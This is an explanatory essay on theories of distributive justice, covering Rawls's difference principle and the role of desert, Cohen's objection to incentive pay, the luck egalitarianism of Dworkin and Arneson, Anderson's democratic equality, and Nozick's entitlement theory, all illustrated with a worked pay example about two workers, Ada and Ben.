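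The objection shows that two things can be equally undeserved and still differ in ways that matter. It would be a strong objection to any plan to make Ada slower or force her into the demanding job, but Rawls wants neither. He says that the arbitrariness of talent is no reason to ignore differences in ability, let alone eliminate them, and that Ada's right to her own abilities falls under the basic liberty that protects her person. He regulates the extra income that her abilities bring her in a particular economy. That income is much less a part of her than her quickness is, because it depends on what customers want and how many other people can do the same work, as the meritocrats' own difficulties with prices showed.

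Goldman's objection therefore weakens the claim that class and talent are equally arbitrary, but it does not establish that Ada should have 60. Anyone who relies on it still has to explain why respecting her as an individual requires that particular sum. Rawls's argument so far is also incomplete, because it gives a reason to doubt her claim to 60 without showing that 50 is right.

### Choosing rules without knowing one's talents

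Rawls says that none of this is strictly an argument for his principles. His official argument is a thought experiment he calls the original position, in which people have to agree, once and for all, on the basic rules of the society they will live in. They are behind a veil of ignorance, so none of them knows their own class, intelligence or strength, or even what they will want out of life. They do know the general facts of economics and psychology, and that they will want what Rawls calls primary social goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Each tries to get as much of these goods as possible, without envying the others or caring how they do.

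The veil of ignorance rules out arguments from self-interest. A rich man might find it convenient to believe that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a poor man to believe the opposite, but neither could argue from his own convenience if he did not know whether he was rich or poor. Similarly, nobody who might turn out to have Ben's score would propose rules that favour high scorers for their own sake.

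Equal division is the obvious first proposal, since nobody can expect more than an equal share and nobody has a reason to accept less. But if some inequality would leave everyone better off than equal division would, people who feel no envy have no reason to refuse it. Rawls thinks that those who gain least have a sort of veto because the parties start from equality, and he concludes that the parties would agree to the difference principle.

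Rawls adds a second argument, which resembles maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty that selects the option whose worst result is best. In Ada and Ben's society, the lowest income is 30 under equal pay, 40 under the modest premium and 30 under pay by contribution, so the rule selects the modest premium.

Maximin is a very cautious rule, and Rawls agrees that it is usually a bad one. He thinks it makes sense only when people can't estimate the odds, care little about what they might gain above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with results they could hardly accept. These conditions fit a choice in which one option might permit serfdom much better than a choice among tolerable options. Suppose that pay by contribution gave Ada 80 and Ben 35. Someone with an even chance of being either would expect 57.5 on average, against 45 under the modest premium, and the worst outcome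 would be only 5 lower. Many sensible people would take that chance. Rawls replies that the parties don't know that the chances are even. That is true because he has described them that way, but a critic can ask why he should.

A more moderate alternative to the difference principle would keep the equal liberties, guarantee everyone a minimum income and otherwise maximise average utility. Rawls admits that his arguments against this view are less decisive than those against pure utilitarianism. His main reply is that its supporters have to say how high the minimum should be, and may be relying on the difference principle without realising it when they do. Some may be, but others could set the minimum at enough to live on decently and defend that level without asking whether it was the highest possible.

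The veto argument does better here because it doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. It depends instead on what the person with less could reasonably accept, which people can consider even when they know who they are.

### Why the principle favours 50 and 40

A fourth scheme helps show how the difference principle works. Ada does the demanding job on alternate days and gets half of her modest premium. She and Ben produce an average of 75 a day, of which she gets 40 and he gets 35.

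| Scheme | Ada | Ben | Verdict under the difference principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 30 | 30 | No unjust inequality, but Ben could have more |
| Alternate days | 40 | 35 | Just, though not the best arrangement |
| Modest premium | 50 | 40 | Fully just |
| Pay by contribution | 60 | 30 | Unjust |

As Ada's pay rises from 30 to 50, Ben's rises too, because the higher pay draws her into more productive work. Beyond 50 she is already doing that work every day, so any further increase comes out of Ben's share. Rawls thinks a society that goes past this point is at greater fault than one that stops short of it. When Ada gets 40 and Ben gets 35, her advantage does him some good, but when she gets 60 and he gets 30, the part of her pay above 50 comes at his expense.

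The principle makes the modest premium fair to Ben because Ada can give him a reason for her extra 10 that he can accept without thinking less of himself, which is that if she had less, he would have less too. She need not claim that she is a better person or that her gain outweighs his loss. A utilitarian might have to make the second claim, since a big enough gain to Ada could justify leaving Ben with less than he would have had under equality.

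Ada might complain that the principle is biased, since it maximises Ben's income and not hers. Rawls answers that nobody can maximise both, and that Ada has already benefited from being born talented, an advantage to which she had no prior claim. Giving extra weight to her gains would favour her twice. Rawls adds that she depends on Ben's willingness to cooperate, because nobody could live well alone. The point about cooperation is harder to apply to the example, in which the two work separately, but in a real economy Ada would need people to grow her food and drive her train.

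Rawls's idea of fairness differs from the meritocrat's. Suppose that next year Ada comes to enjoy the demanding job and would do it for 46. The difference principle would then favour 46 for her and 44 for Ben. A meritocrat who measures merit by contribution would see no reason to change their pay, since Ada still produces 60. Rawls thinks higher pay should cover the costs of training, encourage people to learn and attract them to work where they are most useful, so when a smaller premium will do those things, the rest no longer serves a purpose.

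The principle can give strange results in extreme cases. It would let Ada gain a billion dollars if Ben gained a penny as a result, but not if he lost a penny. Rawls replies that such choices won't arise, because in a society with open schools and competitive markets, many people would train for work like Ada's and great differences in pay would not last. The pay of singers and baseball stars gives some reason to doubt this economic prediction, but the prediction is at least relevant, since Rawls argues that people choosing basic rules may rely on general facts about how societies work.

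### Talents as a common asset

Rawls says that accepting the difference principle in effect means agreeing to treat the distribution of talents as "in some respects a common asset". *Rawls and the Collective Ownership of Natural Abilities* (1990) takes this phrase to imply that people's natural talents are common property. Jackson (1984), in *Desert after Rawls*, argues that this would not follow even if Rawls were right that nobody deserves their talents, because if individuals have no just title to their talents, the community may have none either.

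Jackson is right that a coin on the pavement doesn't belong to the town just because it isn't mine. But Rawls doesn't claim that the community owns Ada's brain. He says that she has a right to her natural assets, as everyone does. He later insisted that he had called the *distribution* of talents a common asset, meaning the fact that people's talents differ. These differences can be useful to everyone. An orchestra needs people who are good at different instruments, and Ben may gain more from living with Ada than with someone whose talents match his own.

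Jackson also thinks the theory would make it unjust for people to use their gifts in any way that doesn't help the least advantaged, however harmless. That would be absurd, but the principle applies to the laws and institutions that divide income, not to each thing a person does. Ada wrongs nobody if she spends every evening on chess problems, and she may take the easy job for life. The principle governs how much the rules let her gain from the demanding job.

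Rawls rejects the view that nature has been unjust to Ben. He writes, "The natural distribution is neither just nor unjust". Genes and the family someone is born into are simply facts, and justice concerns what institutions do with them. A caste society is unjust because it turns an accident of birth into membership of a closed and privileged class, when it could have been organised differently. Rawls is arguing partly against fatalists, who say that life is unfair and that nobody can do much about it. Although nobody can decide what talents Ben is born with, people decide what the demanding job pays and who gets the other 40 of what Ada and Ben produce.

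Rawls's view also protects the gifted. If the distribution of talent were itself unjust, there might be a case for reducing Ada's ability to match Ben's. Rawls says this would not usually help the less fortunate, who do better to let the talented flourish on terms that benefit everyone.

### Desert before and after the rules

Suppose the rules set the pay for a day of the demanding job at 50, and Ada does it. She now has what Rawls calls a legitimate expectation of 50. Because the rules are just and she has done what they require, other people must see that she is paid. But she can't claim that the rules should have set the pay at 60 because she deserved 60 before there were any rules.

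Rawls thinks that a society which set out first of all to reward virtue would be like one that invented property so that it could punish thieves. There are no thieves until there is property, and he thinks there is no way to say who is just until we know what justice requires. He adds that in a perfectly just society everyone would have the same strong wish to act justly, and so would be equally virtuous, but incomes could still differ. (He calls virtue "moral worth" here, which is not the standing that entitles people to respect.)

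Scholars disagree about whether Rawls rejects desert altogether. Jackson thinks he does. On this reading, Rawls holds that effort comes from character, and character from genes and upbringing, so no one deserves anything. Jackson notes that in the first edition Rawls initially says that family and social circumstances determine character "in large part", but drops this qualification by the time he concludes that the talented have no basis for a claim. Jackson thinks this is a loose kind of determinism, and that it conflicts with Rawls's insistence elsewhere that people can change the societies that shape them.

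Bertram (2004), in *Rawls against desert*, thinks this sort of reading takes the famous passage out of context. When Rawls writes that nobody deserves their place in the distribution of talent, he is discussing which economic scheme a whole society should have and whether the gifted can demand one that favours them, not what people may deserve for their work within a scheme. Several readers disagreed in the comments on Bertram's post, including the political theorist Jacob Levy, who said that many intelligent people had found a broader denial of desert in the book.

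Greenblum (2010), in *Distributive and Retributive Desert in Rawls*, takes a middle position. He reads Rawls as rejecting any desert of income that exists before just institutions do, but allowing that people deserve what just institutions promise them. Existing rules may be unjust, so people do not necessarily deserve what those rules give them. If a country's laws promised an ethnic minority worse health care and delivered it, Rawls could still say that the minority deserved better, because just institutions would have given them better.

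The text supports Bertram and Greenblum more than Jackson. In both editions Rawls says that people who do what a just scheme rewards have a claim to their advantages, but that we can't use this kind of desert to decide how to design the scheme. In the revision he added that this is desert in the sense of entitlement. He also keeps the ordinary sense in which the losing side in a game can deserve to win because it played better but had bad luck. Later he called it a truism that nobody morally deserves to be born more gifted than others, or to be born a man rather than a woman. This is a much weaker claim than that nobody deserves anything.

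Jackson does have a point about effort. Rawls writes that willingness to try depends on abilities and circumstances, and that "there seems to be no way to discount" for the good fortune of the better endowed. In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, Arneson (2007) reads this as a claim about what we can know. People may well be responsible for part of their effort, but no public institution could find out how much. This reading fits Rawls's remark that rewarding desert is impracticable, and it means his argument doesn't have to assume determinism.

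Rawls denies only that we can use desert to decide what the rules on income should be. He does not need the stronger claim that people deserve no credit of any kind because their talents are a matter of luck. Ada can be proud of her work, her friends can admire her for it, and under just rules she can say in an ordinary sense that she deserves her 50.

Rawls treats punishment differently from pay, because assault is wrong whether or not there is a law against it, whereas there is no correct wage for a day's work until there is an economy. Michael Sandel objected that if nobody deserves the good results of their character, nobody deserves the bad ones either. Samuel Scheffler defended the distinction. Greenblum thinks that Rawls must give up the idea that people can deserve either pay or punishment prior to just institutions, and would do well to. Whichever of them is right, the proper amount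 of pay, unlike that of punishment, depends on what everyone else can do and wants.

### Cohen: why does Ada need the extra 10?

Cohen objected to the premium itself. Ben's income is 40 under the modest premium because Ada will not do the demanding job for less than 50. She could do exactly the same work for 45, and then Ben would have 45 too, so the premium is needed only because she insists on it. If Ada sincerely accepts that an inequality is unjust unless it is needed to help the worst off, she should ask whether her own premium meets that condition.

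Cohen compared the usual argument for incentives to one that a kidnapper might give. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, that the parents won't get their child back unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. This may be good advice from a family friend, but the kidnapper can hardly offer it as a justification, because he is the one who makes the payment necessary. The comparison concerns the form of the argument, and Ada is not a criminal. But she too would be in an awkward position if she told Ben that her higher pay was for his benefit.

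Some of what Rawls says supports Cohen. Rawls compares the difference principle to fraternity, the attitude of family members who don't want to gain unless the others gain too. A sister with that attitude would not hold out for an extra 10. Rawls also writes that the parties in the original position can't complain about one another's motives. This doesn't excuse Ada, because those are the motives he gives to imaginary people behind the veil, and he warns readers not to confuse them with the motives of citizens in a just society.

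Rawls's defenders usually say that his principles apply to institutions, not to private choices. Ada does her part if she votes for the tax that takes 10 of her 60, pays it honestly and then chooses whichever job suits her. This view has practical advantages, because most people do not know how their choice of career affects the worst off, and most want to choose their own work. Cohen replied that Rawls concentrated on laws and major institutions because they profoundly affect people's lives, and that a society's habits and expectations about pay can affect them just as profoundly. Appealing to freedom of occupation does not meet Cohen's objection either, because he did not propose to force anyone into a job.

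The strength of Cohen's objection depends on how burdensome Ada finds the demanding job, which the income figures leave out. If she really prefers the easy job at 30 to the demanding job at 45, the harder work must be as bad for her as losing more than 15 a day. Then 50 for the demanding job is worth less to her than 35 for the easy one, and she is worse off overall than Ben, who has 40 for easy work. Cohen would not object in that case, because he accepted extra pay that only makes up for a heavier burden. But if Ada would cheerfully do the demanding job for 45 and refuses only because she knows she can get 50, she is using her luck in the natural lottery to get better terms from someone who had less of it. It is hard to see how she can also believe that such luck should work for Ben's benefit.

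Tax officials cannot tell these two Adas apart, so a legislature has good reason to allow both of them the premium. Cohen argues that the second Ada still ought not to take it.

### People who are badly off by choice

Other critics object that the difference principle takes no account of why people are badly off. Rawls identifies the least advantaged mainly by their income and wealth. Arneson objects that Rawls therefore counts a charming, talented man who prefers leisure to money among the worst off, alongside people who can barely find work, even though the man may be living very well. The case reminds Arneson of Alfred Doolittle, the dustman in Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who cheerfully describes himself as one of the undeserving poor. Arneson does not want to punish such people.

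Suppose Carl is as talented as Ada, does the easy job on alternate days and surfs on the others. He averages 15 a day, while Ben earns 30. If we go by income, Carl is worse off than Ben, and society should improve the position of people like Carl even if people like Ben have to pay for it.

Rawls later proposed counting leisure as a primary good. Someone who chose not to work would be treated as if their free time were worth what the least advantaged full-time worker earns. Carl's spare days would then count for 15 a day on average, so he would be level with Ben and have no claim on Ben's wages.

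This deals with Carl, but not with people like Dora, who is as talented as Ada and works full days writing poems that bring in 15. She has no extra leisure to count, so Rawls would still place her below Ben, although she could choose to earn far more than he can. Arneson thinks the difficulty is fundamental. Rawls cared about inequality because people start life with unequal prospects that they did not choose, but income depends on their later choices as well as on those prospects.

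A defender of Rawls can say that the principle concerns the prospects attached to broad social positions, such as that of an unskilled worker, and not particular people. Finding out why each low earner earns so little would also require an intrusive government. These are good reasons for using income as a rough guide, but they don't show that Dora's choice is irrelevant to justice.

Arneson considers a revision that would measure people's prospects once, when they become adults. A person's prospects would be what they could expect to earn by choosing the most rewarding plan of life open to them, and society would make the lowest prospects as high as it could. Dora would then rank with Ada and well above Ben, and what she did with her chances afterwards would be her own responsibility. But because prospects are measured only once, a woman as gifted as Dora or Ada who fell ill at thirty would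 get no help under this revision.

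## Two egalitarian views after Rawls: compensation for bad luck and equal standing

Luck egalitarians, unlike Rawls, ask how people came to have less. They see nothing unfair in Dora's low income, because she chose poetry over better-paid work, but they think it is unfair that Ben has less than Ada because of the talents they were born with.

Ronald Dworkin started this line of thought in 1981 with a two-part article, "What Is Equality?". He wanted people's shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive" (quoted in *Liberalism, justice, and markets*, 2000). On this view, a woman may become richer than her neighbour by saving more or choosing a more profitable trade, but not by being born cleverer. Cohen thought Dworkin had done egalitarians a service by adopting their opponents' strongest point, that people are responsible for what they choose. The American philosopher Elizabeth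 Anderson, an opponent of the view, coined the name "luck egalitarianism" in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the best-known attack on it. According to *Why not be a desertist?* (Brouwer and Mulligan, 2018), Dworkin resisted the label, and Arneson thinks it doesn't fit him.

### Choice and circumstance

Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when the person who took it should have seen the risk and could have declined it. A woman who bets her savings on black at roulette and loses has bad option luck, because she chose the bet even though she didn't choose where the ball landed. A man who went blind after a childhood illness has bad brute luck.

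Dworkin would not make the winners at roulette share with the losers. *Egalitarianism, option luck* quotes his reason that nobody would then gamble, and both winners and losers would miss a kind of life they preferred. Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If everyone can insure against fire at the same price, and a man chooses not to and then loses his house, his loss is a matter of option luck, like a lost gamble.

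Luck egalitarians disagree about some cases. Brouwer and Mulligan describe a reckless motorcyclist whose accident would have happened even if he had ridden carefully. His injuries are option luck if the test is choice, because he chose to ride recklessly, but brute luck if the test is control, because his recklessness made no difference. Ben's case is easier, since he neither chose nor controlled the abilities he was born with.

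They also disagree about what people should have equal amounts of. Dworkin's answer is resources. Arneson's early view was that everyone should reach adulthood with an equal opportunity for welfare, which he then understood as the satisfaction of considered preferences. Cohen preferred "access to advantage", which includes both welfare and resources. He objected to Arneson's view with an example from Dickens. If Tiny Tim would be cheerful without his wheelchair, and Scrooge would be miserable without the money it cost, equal welfare might require Tim to give up the wheelchair.

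How well people choose depends partly on luck. Arneson points out that foresight, perseverance, strength of will and the ability to calculate all owe something to genes and parents, so it is sometimes unfair to hold people fully responsible for choosing badly. Suppose an accountant and a man who can't work out a percentage both sign for the same ruinous loan. Both chose it, but the accountant has much less to complain about. The economist John Roemer proposed comparing people only with others of the same sex, race, class and occupation. If the median smoker in one group smoked for eight years and the median smoker in another for twenty-five, he would give those two smokers the same help with lung cancer, other things equal.

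### Dworkin's insurance market

Dworkin's solution for unequal talents begins with shipwreck survivors on an empty island. Each gets the same number of clamshells, and they bid for the island's land and other resources until nobody would rather have anyone else's bundle, a condition he calls the envy test. The test covers work as well as goods, so a man who wants his neighbour's large harvest counts as envying him only if he would also work his neighbour's hours in the field.

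Then the survivors start to farm. Adrian grows far more than Claude with the same effort, so Claude would rather have Adrian's bundle and his talent. If the survivors auctioned people's labour along with the land to remedy this, others would bid a great deal for Adrian's, so he would have to spend most of his shells to keep it. If he then wrote mediocre poetry instead of farming full-time, he would get almost nothing for those shells. He would envy Claude, who could keep his own labour for very little. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented.

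The same thing happens if we equalise what Ada and Ben are able to earn. She can earn 60 a day and he can earn 30, so she would owe 15 a day whatever job she did. She would keep 45 in the demanding job but only 15 in the easy one, while Ben would have 45 for easy work. In practice she could not afford to leave the job that paid best.

Dworkin therefore moves from an auction to insurance. He imagines that the survivors know the range of incomes the island will offer, but all face the same risk of being unable to earn at any given level. Each can buy a policy that names an income. If a policyholder turns out to have no opportunity to earn that much, the company pays the difference between that income and the most she could earn.

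No real company could sell this policy. *Sovereign Virtue*, a First Things review of Dworkin's book of the same name, explains that people who expected to earn little would buy a lot of cover and people who expected to earn a lot would buy none, so the premiums would not pay for the claims. Dworkin therefore has to ask what cover people would buy if they did not know what their talents would be worth.

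Suppose that half the islanders can earn as much as Ada can and the other half as much as Ben can, that the company only breaks even, and that everyone who can do the demanding job does it.

| Policy | Ada in the demanding job | Ada in the easy job | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Cover up to 60, everyone pays 15 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| Cover up to 40, everyone pays 5 | 55 | 25 | 35 |
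| Cover up to 40, only those who earn 60 pay, and they pay 10 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

The second policy again amounts to full equalisation, and Dworkin thinks sensible buyers would avoid it. Someone who insured at the highest level and then turned out to have a film star's talents would have to act full-time to pay the premium, even if she wanted to be a mechanic. He expects people on average to insure for a decent standard of living, somewhat below the average income, and to prefer premiums that rise with what they actually earn. In the fourth row of the table, Ada can take the easy job and pay nothing.

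A government can imitate this policy by collecting the premiums as income tax and paying the claims as support for people who cannot earn enough. Dworkin concluded that the tax should be progressive, taking a larger percentage from higher incomes. Pomona College's lecture notes on his argument record a doubt about this step. People would probably agree to pay a larger amount if they were rich, because money would matter less to them, but a flat percentage also takes a larger amount from the rich.

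The fourth policy happens to give Ada and Ben the 50 and 40 that Rawls favours because it gives Ben the most. Dworkin instead looks for the cover that people would have bought, so if most of them would have insured only up to 35, his view would give Ben 35 and Ada 55.

Anderson asks why such imaginary purchases should settle what citizens owe one another. Very few people would insure against an extremely rare disability, but those who have it need help as much as anyone. A blind man who likes taking risks would perhaps have bought less cover than a cautious one, and it seems wrong to give him less help for that reason. These objections are strong. Dworkin can reply that insurance markets at least take account of what help costs everyone else, as any theory must, but the prices do not show that the help is enough.

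The rules for claims cause a different problem. To save money, Dworkin's insurance companies would make claimants prove that they can't earn the insured income. *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown 2010) compares two people insured at the thirtieth percentile, the income that 30 percent of people fall below. Jane could earn at the eightieth percentile, so she can take a less well-paid job, or work part-time, and still live decently. John can earn exactly the insured amount if he works as hard as he can at his best-paid job, and he gets no payment if he does anything else. Dworkin's scheme therefore protects talented people from being tied to one job but doesn't protect John.

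*Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) argues that rejecting the labour auction leaves the talented with an advantage that egalitarians can't justify. It also disputes that the auction would enslave the talented. "Slavery" seems too strong a word for having to stay in a well-paid job. Still, Ada has a real complaint under full equalisation, since she would do harder work than Ben for the same money and could not afford to stop.

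### Whether the gap between Ada and Ben is unfair

Ada and Ben differ only in natural talent, so any gap between them is due to brute luck. A luck egalitarian therefore considers it unfair for her to get 60 and him 30, even if every customer paid willingly.

An unfair pay gap may still be the best option available. Ben would have only 30 under equal pay, and most luck egalitarians accept inequalities that leave the worst off no poorer. Cohen thought Ada ought to do the demanding job for 45, but he regarded markets as a compromise with justice that a society may have to make. Dworkin was much more comfortable with markets.

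Suppose a foreign customer starts paying Ada an extra 20 a day for the same work, and none of it can be passed on to Ben. Rawls would not object, since no arrangement could give Ben more than he already has. A luck egalitarian thinks the new gap is unfair, although she need not think the money should be destroyed to close it.

### The letters from the State Equality Board

Anderson thinks luck egalitarians are wrong about the purpose of equality, and she begins with the people they would refuse to help. If an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn, causes a crash and is injured, the strictest version of the view, that of the philosopher Eric Rakowski, would allow the ambulance crew to leave him at the roadside. A post office would have to admit the guide dog of a woman who was born blind, but could turn away the dog of a man who lost his sight through his own bad driving. A daughter who gave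 up her wages to look after a sick parent would have no claim to help if this left her poor, because she chose to do it.

Anderson admits that not every luck egalitarian accepts these results. Many would avoid them with compulsory insurance, because they think people need protection from their own bad judgment. She objects that luck egalitarians who give this reason are telling citizens they are too stupid to run their own lives.

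Her most famous passage concerns the people whom luck egalitarians do want to help. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had written of "the great injustice of the smart and the dumb", who get such different rewards for similar effort. Anderson imagines a State Equality Board that sends people like Ben their compensation with a letter. The letter to the stupid and untalented reads, "Unfortunately, other people don't value what little you have to offer", and promises them a share of what people with "vastly superior" abilities have produced. Another letter tells the ugly that nobody wants to marry them but that the money may help.

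Anderson knows that nobody proposes to send such letters. She objects to the reason for the payment, which is that Ben is inferior to Ada, when he ought to be able to claim the money as her equal. She distinguishes compassion, which responds to suffering and ends when the suffering ends, from pity, which involves comparing the sufferer with oneself. A luck egalitarian would compensate even a comfortable man if others got more out of their talents than he got out of his, and Anderson takes that to be pity.

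Dworkin's rules for claims are uncomfortably similar to the letters. A claimant has to show that he can't earn at the insured level, then at the next level down, and so on until he reaches a level where he can't show this. Ben would have to argue that he lacks ability, and an IQ score of 85 might be his best evidence. Anderson adds that any such system rewards people for describing themselves as helpless.

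### A society of equals

Anderson calls her alternative democratic equality, and it is the best-known form of relational egalitarianism. Its aim is to end oppression, meaning relations in which some people dominate, exploit, exclude or demean others, and to create a community whose members treat one another as equals. There, people owe one another reasons that the other person could accept, and nobody has to act inferior to be heard.

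Goods matter because people need some of them to live in this way. Anderson uses the economist Amartya Sen's idea of a capability, something a person is effectively free to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. She thinks citizens must guarantee one another the capabilities they need to live as human beings, take part in the economy and act as citizens. People who can work may have to do so to get an income. Because the guarantee lasts a lifetime, it covers the reckless driver's operation.

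In Anderson's view, equality requires only that everyone have enough of most capabilities. Everyone must have the same number of votes, but people can stand as equals even if only a few have studied literary theory, as long as everyone can read. She also says that a poor card player has no complaint if skill at cards does not determine anyone's status. The same principle applies to intelligence, though intelligence is harder to keep separate from status because schools and employers select people for it. It would be unjust to exclude or dominate people because of a low intelligence score. Anderson allows some exceptions for people with mental disabilities so severe that they can't function as agents, which makes it less clear what her view guarantees them.

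Like Rawls, she thinks the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns what people do about it. She says that democratic equality "has nothing special to say to the stupid and the untalented". Ben's claim depends on his job, because on her view anyone who works full-time must have enough to live as an equal. A minimum wage or tax credits can ensure this.

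She also doesn't think that low-paid workers live off the talents of others. Executives could not close so many deals if they had to answer their own phones, and Michael Jordan could not have scored so many baskets if nobody had swept the court. She doubts that inborn ability explains much of the inequality in capitalist countries, because the largest fortunes come from ownership and society invests far more in some people's skills than in others'. The weak correlation between IQ scores and income fits her view, although people can have inborn gifts that intelligence tests don't measure.

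Unequal pay is therefore compatible with equal standing. Suppose 30 a day is enough for Ben to live decently in his society. Anderson could then accept Ada earning 60, provided Ada can't use the extra money to buy influence over elections or to make Ben defer to her. Anderson thinks the difference principle is too demanding, since it might require large sacrifices from people slightly above the bottom for tiny gains to those below them. But she would narrow the gap between the highest and lowest wages, and narrow it further the more easily people could turn money into higher status.

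Equal pay, on the other hand, can exist alongside very unequal standing. Suppose Ada and Ben get 45 each, but Ben has to step off the pavement when Ada passes, and nobody with a score below 100 may sit on a jury. Someone who looked only at incomes would see no injustice here, whereas Anderson can say exactly what is wrong and that no sum of money would make up for it.

### How luck egalitarians reply

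In *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), his reply to Anderson, Arneson gives up strict equality. He prefers the view that helping people matters more the worse off they are, and less if they are responsible for their own bad situation. On this view, the driver dying at the roadside keeps a strong claim to help even though he caused the crash, because he is about as badly off as anyone can be. Other luck egalitarians say that fairness is only one part of morality, and that a duty to relieve suffering can require the ambulance crew to treat him even if he has no claim in fairness. Both answers deal with the harshest cases, but they do so by relying on something besides the difference between choice and luck.

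The letter to Ben is also easy to rewrite so that it isn't insulting. It could say that his work pays less than Ada's because of what customers want and how few people can do what she does, that neither of them is responsible for this, and that she has no better claim than he has to the benefit. But the board would still have to investigate. Dora earns even less than Ben, and before the board can send him the money and refuse it to her, it has to find out that she could earn more and he could not. A tax on high earnings and a supplement to low ones would avoid these questions, but Dora would get the supplement too. Luck egalitarians seem to have to choose between treating Dora and Ben alike and examining Ben's abilities.

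Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Democratic Egalitarianism versus Luck Egalitarianism*, argues that many of Anderson's criticisms apply to her own view, and that luck egalitarians can accept much of what she says without giving up theirs. Both claims are plausible. Anderson's guarantee requires officials to decide who is too disabled to work, which can also be humiliating. A man whom others despise for how he was born has suffered bad brute luck, so a luck egalitarian who counts respect among the goods of life can condemn his treatment.

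Luck egalitarians can also challenge Anderson. Suppose that Ada gets 6,000 a day and Ben gets 60, that 60 is plenty to live on, and that strict laws keep Ada's money out of politics. Ben works as long and as hard as she does. He still seems to have a complaint, and Anderson has trouble explaining what it is. Anderson could reply that so much money always ends up buying status, whatever the laws are. That is probably true, but Ben's complaint does not seem to depend on this prediction about societies.

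### Whether desert explains these judgments better

Luck egalitarians let people keep the results of their choices, but Brouwer and Mulligan argue that this is not the same as giving people what they deserve. They take desert to depend on what people contribute to society, and they offer three cases in which their view gives a different answer from luck egalitarianism and, they think, a better one.

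In the imaginary state of Ludville, the government corrects every inequality that comes from brute luck and then burns most of what the country produces, leaving its citizens close to starvation. Luck egalitarians have no objection to this distribution, because the only inequalities left come from choice, whereas Brouwer and Mulligan say that the citizens deserve more for their work. But a theory of unfair inequality doesn't have to explain every evil. Desert doesn't explain everything that is bad in Ludville either, since a baby there has contributed nothing and its hunger is surely as bad as its parents'.

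Another case is Bill Gates, who owes his success partly to his intelligence and his wealthy parents. A luck egalitarian would redistribute the wealth that came from this good luck, while Brouwer and Mulligan think he deserves a reward for what he contributed. They also compare two mothers who stay at home to raise their children. Ann chose to have a child, and Nancy had one because her contraception failed. They think luck egalitarians must compensate only Nancy, although both women do the same useful work. This example is better than the one about Gates, since few people have firm views about how much he should keep. It supports paying people for useful work whether or not they chose it, but it does not show that Ada deserves 60 and not 50, because the mothers differ in their choices and not in their talents.

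The remaining case is a house fire. Shirley is trapped inside and the fire brigade is slow to arrive. Her neighbour Tracy climbs in through a window and carries her out, but suffers burns that need expensive treatment. Because Tracy chose the risk, her injuries are bad option luck by Dworkin's definition, and a strict luck egalitarian would have her pay for the treatment herself. Brouwer and Mulligan think she should receive compensation that includes her medical care.

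Luck egalitarians have tried to avoid this result. Zofia Stemplowska argues that if everyone shares a duty to save lives, Tracy has done more than her share and the others should make up the difference. Brouwer and Mulligan answer that nobody had a duty to enter a burning house. Nir Eyal would withhold compensation only from people who chose wrongly as well as freely, and Tracy did not choose wrongly. Brouwer and Mulligan reply that his view would require full compensation for every such loss. If a rich woman ran out of her uninsured mansion to save a child and the mansion burned down meanwhile, they doubt that society would owe her millions. They say that a just reward depends on what she contributed, not on what she lost.

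That answer creates a problem for their original case. Suppose that Tracy deserves a reward of 5,000 for saving Shirley, and that treating Tracy's burns costs 40,000. If Tracy had escaped unhurt, her contribution would have been the same, and so would her reward. So she gets 5,000 and still owes 35,000, although the case was meant to show that someone should pay her hospital bill. Brouwer and Mulligan could raise the reward to match her sacrifice, but then her desert would rest on sacrifice rather than contribution, and Mulligan himself rejects burdens as a basis for desert.

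Now suppose Shirley had died from the smoke before Tracy reached her. Tracy would be just as badly burned but, by any ordinary measure, would have contributed nothing. Most people would still want the hospital to treat her on the same terms. They seem to be responding to her courage and her need, neither of which is a contribution.

A broader notion of desert does better. Knight, in *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice*, points out that a person can be responsible for a disaster without deserving it. A man who gambles away his wages is responsible for being hungry, but it would be harsh to say he deserves to starve. For this reason, Knight thinks desert matches our judgments better than responsibility does, though he doesn't claim it is the best account of justice. Tracy does not deserve to be ruined either, and we can see this without putting a price on what she did.

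On Anderson's view, the hospital should treat Tracy because she is a citizen who needs treatment. It should treat Shirley for the same reason, even if Shirley started the fire by falling asleep with a cigarette, so Anderson doesn't need to decide what either of them deserves.

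## The libertarian view: people may keep what their talents earn without deserving it

Libertarians don't rely on desert either, but unlike Anderson they conclude that nobody may take part of Ada's pay and give it to Ben. Meritocrats defend high pay by arguing that talented people deserve it for what they contribute, and many egalitarians reply that nobody deserves to be born talented. If libertarians are right, this dispute matters less than either side supposes, because Ada could be entitled to her 60 without deserving it. Babcock notes that Rawls and Nozick both refused to base income on desert, although they disagreed about almost everything that follows from that. He also thinks merit is a poor defence of markets, since some people get rich by luck and others by behaving badly.

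### Entitlement depends on history

Nozick set out the best-known version of this view in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His entitlement theory has three principles. Justice in acquisition covers how people may come to own things that nobody owns. Justice in transfer covers how things may pass from one owner to another, for example by sale or gift but not by theft or fraud. Rectification covers what to do when people have broken these rules. Without past injustice, a distribution would be just if everyone had acquired what they held in line with the first two principles.

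Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in logic. Valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions, and just transfers from a just distribution lead only to another just distribution. But he says the comparison fails in one way, because a statement is true if someone could have deduced it from true premises, while a thief isn't entitled to his loot just because his victims could have given it to him.

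The same incomes can therefore be just in one country and unjust in another. Nozick calls most other theories patterned, meaning that shares must vary with some feature of people, such as their needs, efforts or marginal product. One of his examples is "Distribute according to I.Q.", which would pay Ada more than Ben whatever either had done. His own theory has no pattern, because wages, gifts, winnings and inheritances follow no single rule. He sums it up in a slogan he admits is a great simplification, "From each as they choose, to each as they are chosen."

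Nozick adds that nobody holds all of a society's wealth and hands it out, so he thinks it misleading to ask how "society" should distribute it. He contrasts this with an adult who has cut a pie carelessly for children and can cut it again.

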